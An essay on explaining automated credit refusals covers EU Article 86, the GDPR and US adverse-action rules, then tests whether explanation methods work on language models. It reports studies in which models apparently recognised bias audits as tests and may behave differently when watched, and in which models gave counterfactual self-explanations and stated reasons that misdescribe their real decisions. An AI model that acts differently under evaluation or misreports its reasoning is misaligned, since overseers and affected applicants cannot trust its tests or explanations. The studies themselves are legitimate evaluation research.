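Article 86 applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right. If the model refuses Ana by itself, she can use the GDPR. If a loan officer reviews her score and her case before refusing her, the decision may no longer be solely automated, and Article 86 could apply. The GDPR leaves fewer such cases uncovered than it did when legislators drafted Article 86. In *Wissenschaftliches Rechtsgutachten zur Erläuterungspflicht nach Art. 86 KI-VO*, a legal opinion for the Austrian government, Wendehorst and Dorffner (2025) cite a 2023 ruling in which the CJEU treated a credit agency's score as an automated decision in its own right,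 provided the lender's choice depends heavily on it. They argue that Article 86 must still reach somewhat further, to any use of a system's output that is likely to influence the outcome substantially, but courts may not adopt this reading.

Article 86 of the AI Act has formally applied since 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act that July and postponed Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, which now start on 2 December 2027 for systems in Annex III. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so the postponement does not cover it. The amendment did not change the article's wording and kept the Act's general start date, as FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) also shows.

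The postponement may still deprive Article 86 of most of its effect for now. The article covers only high-risk systems, and Article 6(2), which classifies the Annex III systems as high-risk, has been postponed. The new start dates don't settle whether Article 86 can apply to credit models before then. A lender could argue that no credit model is legally high-risk until December 2027. An applicant could reply that Article 86 refers directly to the list in Annex III, and that legislators could have postponed Article 86 too if they had wanted to.

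Under the amended Article 111, the Act's rules for high-risk systems apply to a system already in use before the postponed date only if its design changes significantly after that date. Systems used by public authorities are an exception and must comply by August 2030. A private lender that keeps its present model could therefore argue that Article 86 still doesn't apply to it in 2028.

Official guidance could help. In January 2026 the European consumer organisation BEUC asked for guidelines on Article 86 (*Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making*, 2026). In June 2026 EU bodies were still drafting joint guidelines on how the GDPR and the AI Act fit together, and could adopt a final version by the end of the year, according to IAPP's *A view from Brussels* (2026).

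Borrowers may have a more direct route to an explanation, because the EU's 2023 Consumer Credit Directive requires member states to give consumers a right to have automated credit assessments explained. The national laws are due to apply from 20 November 2026.

### American refusal notices

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, require a lender that refuses credit to give specific reasons. The lender's statement must indicate the principal reason or reasons, as Cooley's *CFPB Mandates Additional Specificity in Adverse Action Communications* (2023) explains. The regulation's official commentary, quoted in Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB revisits adverse action notice requirements when using artificial intelligence* (2023), adds that the reasons must "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". Regulation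 B includes sample forms with common reasons, but a lender that picks the nearest match from a form breaks the rule if its model used something else.

A different law also requires lenders who buy credit scores to disclose the "key factors" that lowered an applicant's score, in order of importance. According to Circular 2023-03 (Federal Register, 2024), which cites the commentary to Regulation B, disclosing these factors doesn't satisfy the duty to give specific reasons for a refusal.

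That circular was one of two in which the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) applied these rules to complex models. In the first, from 2022, the bureau warned that lenders owe specific reasons even when they use advanced algorithms (CU Times, *CFPB Issues Warning to Lenders Using AI for Credit Decisioning*, 2022). In the 2023 circular, it added that broad or vague reasons are generally not enough. If an algorithm rejects an applicant because of their profession, for instance, the lender shouldn't give insufficient income as the reason. Mogilnicki and Stein (2023), in *CFPB Circular On AI Credit Denials At Odds With Existing Law*, objected that the bureau was departing from the law and creating uncertainty.

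In May 2025 the bureau withdrew 67 guidance documents, which may include one or both circulars. A lender that wants to cite either circular should first check the list in the withdrawal notice. The SBA Office of Advocacy's *CFPB Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions* (2025) describes the withdrawal as not necessarily final. According to NCLC's *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025), the bureau didn't dispute the content of any of the documents and acted mainly because it now prefers not to issue guidance.

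*CFPB Issues AI Underwriting Guidance On Adverse Action Notices*, in the trade magazine National Mortgage Professional, has since reported a new circular on the same subject, numbered 2026-03 and dated 5 May 2026. The magazine may have confused it with the 2022 circular, because the descriptions are very similar and the earlier one was numbered 2022-03.

The Act and the regulation require specific reasons, and the official commentary requires those reasons to match what the model scored, so withdrawing any of these circulars doesn't change the duty.

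### Four explanations of Ana's refusal

Suppose the lender could send Ana any one of these:

| Explanation | What it tells Ana | Her data it mentions |
|---|---|---|
| Reason codes | Your income and length of employment counted most against you | income, years |
| Anchor | We almost always refuse people with an income of 40 and two years in the job | income, years |
| Counterfactual | We would have approved you with an income of 50 | income |
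| Partial dependence plot | The share we approve rises from none at an income of 30 to everyone at 70 | income |

None of the explanations mentions Ana's debt, although the lender used it. Under the CJEU's ruling, she must be able to understand which of her data the lender used, so in Europe each explanation would need at least a list of all three features. Article 86 would also require the lender to explain the model's role, such as whether a loan officer could have overruled it, and querying the model cannot reveal that.

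Of the four explanations, only the reason codes clearly suit the American duty. Ana's income puts her 16.7 points below the average applicant and her years in the job put her 10.8 below, while her debt puts her 13.3 above, so income and years in the job are her principal reasons on the usual comparison with the average. This works because the lender can read the points from its own formula. If it estimated them with LIME or SHAP instead, the list would look the same but might name a factor that hardly mattered, making the notice inaccurate. In Europe, the list could supply some of the "main elements" under Article 86, but not the procedure that the GDPR requires, because it doesn't show how the lender combines the features or where the cut-off is.

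Ana's anchor names the same two features, but anchors can also include conditions that did not count against the applicant, so they are not a reliable source of reasons for an American notice. In Europe, the problem is that an anchor reads like a rule the lender follows. This lender has no such rule, since it would approve applicant G, who has Ana's income and years and no debt. A lender that presented the anchor as its policy would misdescribe the principles it "actually applied". This is an inference from the ruling, which doesn't discuss anchors.

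The counterfactual happens to name one of Ana's two principal reasons but omits the other. With a different distance scale, the search would have returned "if you had owed nothing". An American notice that gave her debt as the principal reason would be wrong, because she owes less than most applicants. Barocas and colleagues distinguish justifying a past decision from guiding the next one. The American duty concerns the past decision, so a lender may add a counterfactual to the notice but shouldn't replace the reasons with it.

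A partial dependence plot can't serve as a refusal notice, because it contains no reason specific to Ana. It has a more plausible use in Europe, where companies must also give meaningful information about a model's logic when they collect people's data, before any decision exists. A plot of the average score could illustrate how the lender treats income in general. Ana's ICE curve would be better for explaining her own refusal, because it shows the income at which her decision switches. This is close to what the CJEU meant by the extent of a variation in the data.

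### The legal case for counterfactuals

Wachter and colleagues argued for counterfactuals in 2017, the year before the GDPR took effect. They believed the GDPR contained no binding right to an explanation of individual decisions, because such a right appears only in its recitals, the introductory paragraphs that guide interpretation. They therefore proposed that companies should offer counterfactuals anyway, for both favourable and unfavourable decisions. A counterfactual serves their three aims for an explanation, is easy for a layperson to follow and reveals little of the company's trade secrets.

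In its 2025 ruling, the CJEU accepted that information about how different data would have changed the result could be clear enough. But it also recognised the binding right to an explanation that Wachter and colleagues thought was missing, so a counterfactual that once exceeded the legal minimum now has to meet a demanding standard.

The main objection is that a counterfactual omits the logic of the decision, which is what the GDPR refers to. A second lender that ignores debt and years and approves anyone who earns at least 50 would give Ana the same counterfactual as the first lender, an income of 50, although it applies a different principle. If she changed employer to earn 50, the second lender would approve her, but the first would refuse her again. BEUC's position on Article 86 supports the objection, because BEUC wants consumers to learn which data a company used and how those data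 led to the outcome. However, BEUC is a campaigning organisation, and its paper is a view of what the law should achieve.

The objection is much weaker against a set of counterfactuals. Suppose the first lender tells Ana that an income of $50,000, a debt of zero or four years in the job would each have been enough. She then knows that all three features count, and that $10,000 more income counts as much as $10,000 less debt or two more years in the job. The second lender could list only the income change, so the two sets of explanations show that the lenders use different logic.

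Together, the three counterfactuals also reveal the trade secret. If Ana knows that the lender adds up weighted features, she can work out its whole decision rule from them and her own application. The argument that counterfactuals protect secrets is therefore strongest when the lender gives only one, but a single counterfactual also explains the least. A European lender that withholds the others to protect its formula may have to justify this to an authority or a court.

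The only reason for a lender not to disclose such a short formula is secrecy. The CJEU ruled out complex formulas as explanations, but Ana could easily follow a letter in which the lender explained how it adds up income, debt and years, gave her score of 40 and the cut-off of 50, and named income and length of employment as the main reasons. That letter would also contain what an American notice requires. A lender whose model has hundreds of trees could not explain it as briefly, and would have to combine a list of the data it used, the main reasons and several counterfactuals. The CJEU left national courts to decide how much of this is enough.

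## Do these methods work on language models?

Explaining a refusal gets harder if the lender replaces its formula with a language model. Suppose Ana now describes her finances in a letter and the model writes the reply. Anchors, counterfactuals and partial dependence plots use only a model's inputs and outputs, so they still apply in principle, but they require those inputs and outputs to have several properties that a letter and a reply lack.

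A letter has no fixed list of features. The explainer could treat each word, sentence or stated fact as a feature, and things Ana never states may matter too. Kearney, Binns and Gal (2025), in *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk*, found that signs of race, gender and age in a user's writing consistently influenced models' answers in areas such as medicine, law and salaries.

Applicants' letters are also harder to alter than rows of numbers. An income of 40 in a table can be changed to any other income, but randomly changing the words in a letter mostly produces nonsense, and a model's response to nonsense is a poor guide to how it treats applicants.

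The replies cause problems too. A language model usually chooses its words partly at random, so it may approve a letter on one run and refuse the same letter on the next. The wording of refusals also varies. "We cannot lend to you" and "Please reapply once your debt is lower" both mean that Ana doesn't get the loan, but someone has to decide to count them as the same answer.

Goethals, Provost and Sedoc (2026), in *Prompt-Counterfactual Explanations for Generative AI System Behavior*, handle the output by adding a classifier, a second model that labels each reply, and treating the two models as one black box. They run each prompt several times and use the share of replies with a given label, or an average score, as the prediction. Ana's letter might get a refusal in 8 of 10 replies, and the explainer can look for changes that bring that share below half. The explanation also depends on the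 classifier, so if the classifier mislabels polite refusals as approvals, the explanation will be wrong.

### Anchors on text

Anchors needs realistic rewordings, which a language model can provide in place of the default placeholders. When Lopardo and colleagues repeated their experiments with replacements from BERT, an early language model, their conclusions about which words end up in an anchor still held.

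Yu and colleagues ran Anchors on language models, but only on tasks with a fixed set of labels. In one test, Gemma 2 sorted news articles by topic. Ordinary Anchors took 259 seconds per explanation, and their version, which reuses earlier rules, took 89. Coverage was about 0.5 for both, but it was measured on altered versions of the same text, so this doesn't mean that a typical anchor applied to half of all articles.

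Free-text replies would make the search much slower. Checking that a rule's precision is above 0.95 can take about 250 altered inputs. If the explainer needs ten replies to each altered letter to find the usual answer, the check takes about 2,500 replies. Using one reply per letter is faster, but it mixes the effect of the alteration with the model's randomness. If the model refuses Ana's unaltered letter only 80% of the time, even a rule that fixes every word has a precision of 0.8, so her letter may have no anchor.

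### Counterfactual edits to a prompt

Goethals and colleagues look for the parts of a prompt that are responsible for some property of the output:

1. Run the original prompt, usually ten times, and check that the score is above a chosen threshold.
2. Replace one word with underscores, run the new prompt ten times, and repeat for every other word.
3. Report each word whose removal brings the score below the threshold.
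4. Try groups of the remaining words, smallest first, until there are five explanations or a minute has passed.

In one experiment, two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 1B, continued news headlines into articles, and a classifier labelled the articles left, centre or right. The headline "RFK Jr. challenges Trump to debate after 'Democrat plant' accusation" led to right-leaning articles in 8 of 10 runs with each model. Hiding "RFK" reduced this to 3 for Llama. For OLMo, hiding "Trump" reduced it to 0, but hiding "to" also reduced it to 1. The word "to" is very unlikely to carry a political leaning, so OLMo may have been responding to the oddness of a headline with a gap in it.

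Ten runs per word is also a very small sample. Suppose a prompt produces right-leaning articles 60% of the time and no single word affects that rate. Ten runs will give fewer than five such articles about one time in six, so for a ten-word headline the procedure would produce at least one false explanation more than 80% of the time. With 100 runs per word, the number Goethals and colleagues used for rare toxic outputs, each word's chance of a false result falls to about 2%.

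Their test on new headlines is better evidence. They took the 20 words that appeared in explanations most often relative to how often they were used, and picked the 100 unused headlines that contained the most of them. OLMo's articles for these headlines leaned right 49.8% of the time, compared with 38.3% for random headlines. Replacing the 20 words with synonyms, such as "Israeli prime minister" for "Netanyahu", cut the figure to 31.4%, so the wording had an effect apart from the headlines' topics, even if some of the individual explanations were due to chance.

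Hiding a sentence of Ana's letter could show that the refusal depended on her two years in the job, but not how many years she needs. To find that number, the explainer has to write new values into the letter and query the model again, as it would with a table.

### Varying one attribute

A partial dependence plot needs a measurable feature to vary, such as an applicant's stated age, which the explainer can write into every letter. Some of the resulting letters will be implausible, like one that gives an age of 25 but mentions 30 years of work, so the problem of extrapolation remains.

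*Discrimination by LLMs* (2025) comes close to a partial dependence plot. It varied the stated age in requests to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, and people aged 25 and 45 were more likely to get a "yes" than people aged 65, with the strongest effect at 25. Three ages are too few to show the shape of a curve, and both models are now old. On loans, *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers* (2025) plotted SHAP scores, not average predictions, against features such as the applicant's debt-to-income ratio. The language models relied on many of the same features as a conventional tree-based model, but less strongly.

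In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) tested newer models by changing only the name on each profile. They used 12 profiles each for hiring, lending and medical triage. They put the same 40 names, each suggesting a race and gender, on every profile, just as partial dependence sets a feature to the same value in every row. They sent 40,726 requests to Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Terra, Kimi K3, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3.5, asking for a rating, a yes-or-no decision or a ranking of four candidates.

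None of the 36 planned comparisons between groups was significant after correction for multiple testing. In hiring, Black applicants received ratings 0.047 points higher than White applicants did on a five-point scale. Candidate order had at least as large an effect as any demographic attribute, and candidates listed first gained 0.11 places in the rankings.

A smaller test of different instructions in the same study shows why every value has to go into every profile. Black and White names had appeared on different mixes of applications, and there seemed to be a gap of 0.32 against Black applicants. The gap shrank to 0.01 when the researchers compared names on the same applications. Like a marginal plot, the first comparison had mixed the effect of the name with the effects of other differences between the applications.

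Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026), in *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring Decisions*, did find differences when they stated each candidate's race, gender and disability outright. They tested 29 models on 177 occupations. Models trained to follow instructions chose women 13% more often than otherwise identical men, and Black candidates 8% more often than White ones, but disabled candidates 6% less often than others. The two results are compatible, because a name is a weaker signal than an explicit statement and the studies used different models. An auditor who varies only names could therefore miss an effect that appears when applicants state the attribute.

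A language model may also behave differently in a test than in real use. When Vohra and Ravikiran presented the same profile under four names, the models ranked all four equally every time. When asked what the request was for, the models said it was a fairness or bias test 89% of the time, although the question didn't suggest that answer. They also gave equal ranks when only a hobby or neighbourhood differed, so the ties don't prove that the models were hiding a preference. But a plot made from such obvious tests may not describe decisions about real applicants.

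### Asking the model for its own counterfactual

Ana could skip all this and ask the model what would have changed its decision. The answer will be fluent, but it is true only if the model would really decide differently. Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, tested this as follows:

1. Ask the model for a decision.
2. Ask it to change the input so that it would have decided the other way.
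3. Submit the changed input in a new conversation and see whether the decision changes.
4. Compare the size of the change with the smallest change that works.

The last step requires knowing the true nearest counterfactual, so the researchers used small tasks with two to four features, such as predicting from age and education whether someone earns more than $50,000. They queried the model on every possible combination of feature values, fewer than 2,000 per task.

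When models were asked simply for a counterfactual, the changes they gave nearly always altered the prediction but were far too large. OpenAI's o3 gave the largest house available, with five bedrooms and 10,000 square feet, in 46% of cases when asked what would make a house worth more than $1.5 million. This is like telling Ana that she would have been approved with an income of a million and no debt.

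When the researchers asked for the smallest change, the models usually changed too little. On the income task, the average share of changes that worked fell from 97% to 36%. The table shows how often each model found a true nearest counterfactual when asked for one. The last column comes from a separate test in which the model had to pick which of four houses was nearest to a given house, using the same distance measure.

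| Model | Income (%) | House prices (%) | Heart disease (%) | Nearest of four (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | 31.5 | 9.9 | 15.9 | 58 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 8.8 | 7.3 | 10.9 | 72 |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 3.9 | 11.6 | 19.0 | 99 |
| DeepSeek-R1 70B | 4.2 | 13.2 | 17.3 | 100 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 20.7 | 9.5 | 9.9 | 71 |
| GPT-4.1 | 31.1 | 11.2 | 10.3 | 72 |
| o3 | 26.2 | 23.9 | 17.5 | 100 |

o3 and the DeepSeek models did almost perfectly on the separate test of distances, so difficulty with distances can't explain their failures. Unstable decisions don't explain the failures either, at least for Llama. When Mayne and colleagues reworded the income question in 50 ways, 91.4% of Llama's failed counterfactuals failed under every wording. They also read 30 of the larger DeepSeek model's reasoning traces, the working it writes out before answering, and found no attempt to predict its own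 decision. Telling it to do so raised its success rate on house prices only from 21% to 23%.

Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar (2025), in *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?*, ran a similar test on seven open-weight models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3, Mistral and DeepSeek-R1 families, with tasks that included mathematics. In one example, Llama had to revise a problem about a box of sweets so that its answer would be 25. The correct answer to the revised problem was 22, and Llama answered 26 when it solved that problem afresh. When the researchers asked only for a revised problem, no model got the intended answer more than 13% of the time. When they first had the models identify the parts of the problem behind the original answer, Mistral Small's rate rose from 0% to over 70%, but no other model exceeded 10%. Arithmetic errors could cause such failures, so these failures are weaker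 evidence about self-knowledge than those on the income task.

The same study shows why the check needs a new conversation. With the simple request, keeping the earlier exchange visible raised Mistral Small's success rate in mathematics from 0% to 86%, but lowered Llama 3.3 70B's rate on decisions about people, such as loans, from 90% to 77%. If Ana asks in the same chat whether her revised application would succeed, the answer may not match the decision she would get by submitting it as a new application.

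### Results from 2026

Larger language models are better at editing a text so that their own decision about it changes. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) tested ten Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models with between 1 and 72 billion parameters. On film reviews, the smallest Llama model's edits changed its own verdict 4% of the time, and the largest one's 89% of the time. Asking a model to list the decisive words first made its edits smaller and closer to the words people had marked as important, but didn't consistently make them succeed more often. The study measured how much of the text stayed the same, but didn't check whether a smaller edit would have worked. Its models also date from 2024, so it doesn't show whether the newest models can find their own nearest counterfactuals.

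A failed counterfactual is a false statement about the model, and an applicant who acts on it will probably be refused again. The failure doesn't show that the model makes bad decisions, because the test doesn't compare decisions with the truth. The model's explanations may also still contain some information about how it decides.

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, measured that information in 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Each model made a decision and explained it in ordinary prose. Other models then predicted its decision on a similar case, with and without the explanation. The measure is the share of possible improvement that the explanation achieves:

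gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

For example, a rise in accuracy from 80% to 86% is a gain of 6 of a possible 20 points, or 30%. Over 7,000 pairs of cases, the gains ranged from 11% to 37%. A model's own explanations also helped 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points more than explanations from other models that had made the same decision. A model's explanations therefore seem to draw on some information about the model that an outside observer lacks, though the advantage is small.

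Between 5% and 15% of the explanations led every predictor to the wrong answer. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue into four men rather than swerve and kill four women, citing a principle of not intervening. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve.

Shorter explanations can mislead too. In *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026), the attribute that models named as decisive matched the one that best accounted for their choices only 57% of the time. When the two differed, removing or neutralising the attribute inferred from the choices changed the decision more often than doing so to the one the model had named.

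The lender can check a counterfactual from its model before sending it to Ana. It submits the changed letter several times as a new application and counts the approvals. This shows whether the change works, but to find out whether a smaller change would have been enough, the lender still has to run its own search.
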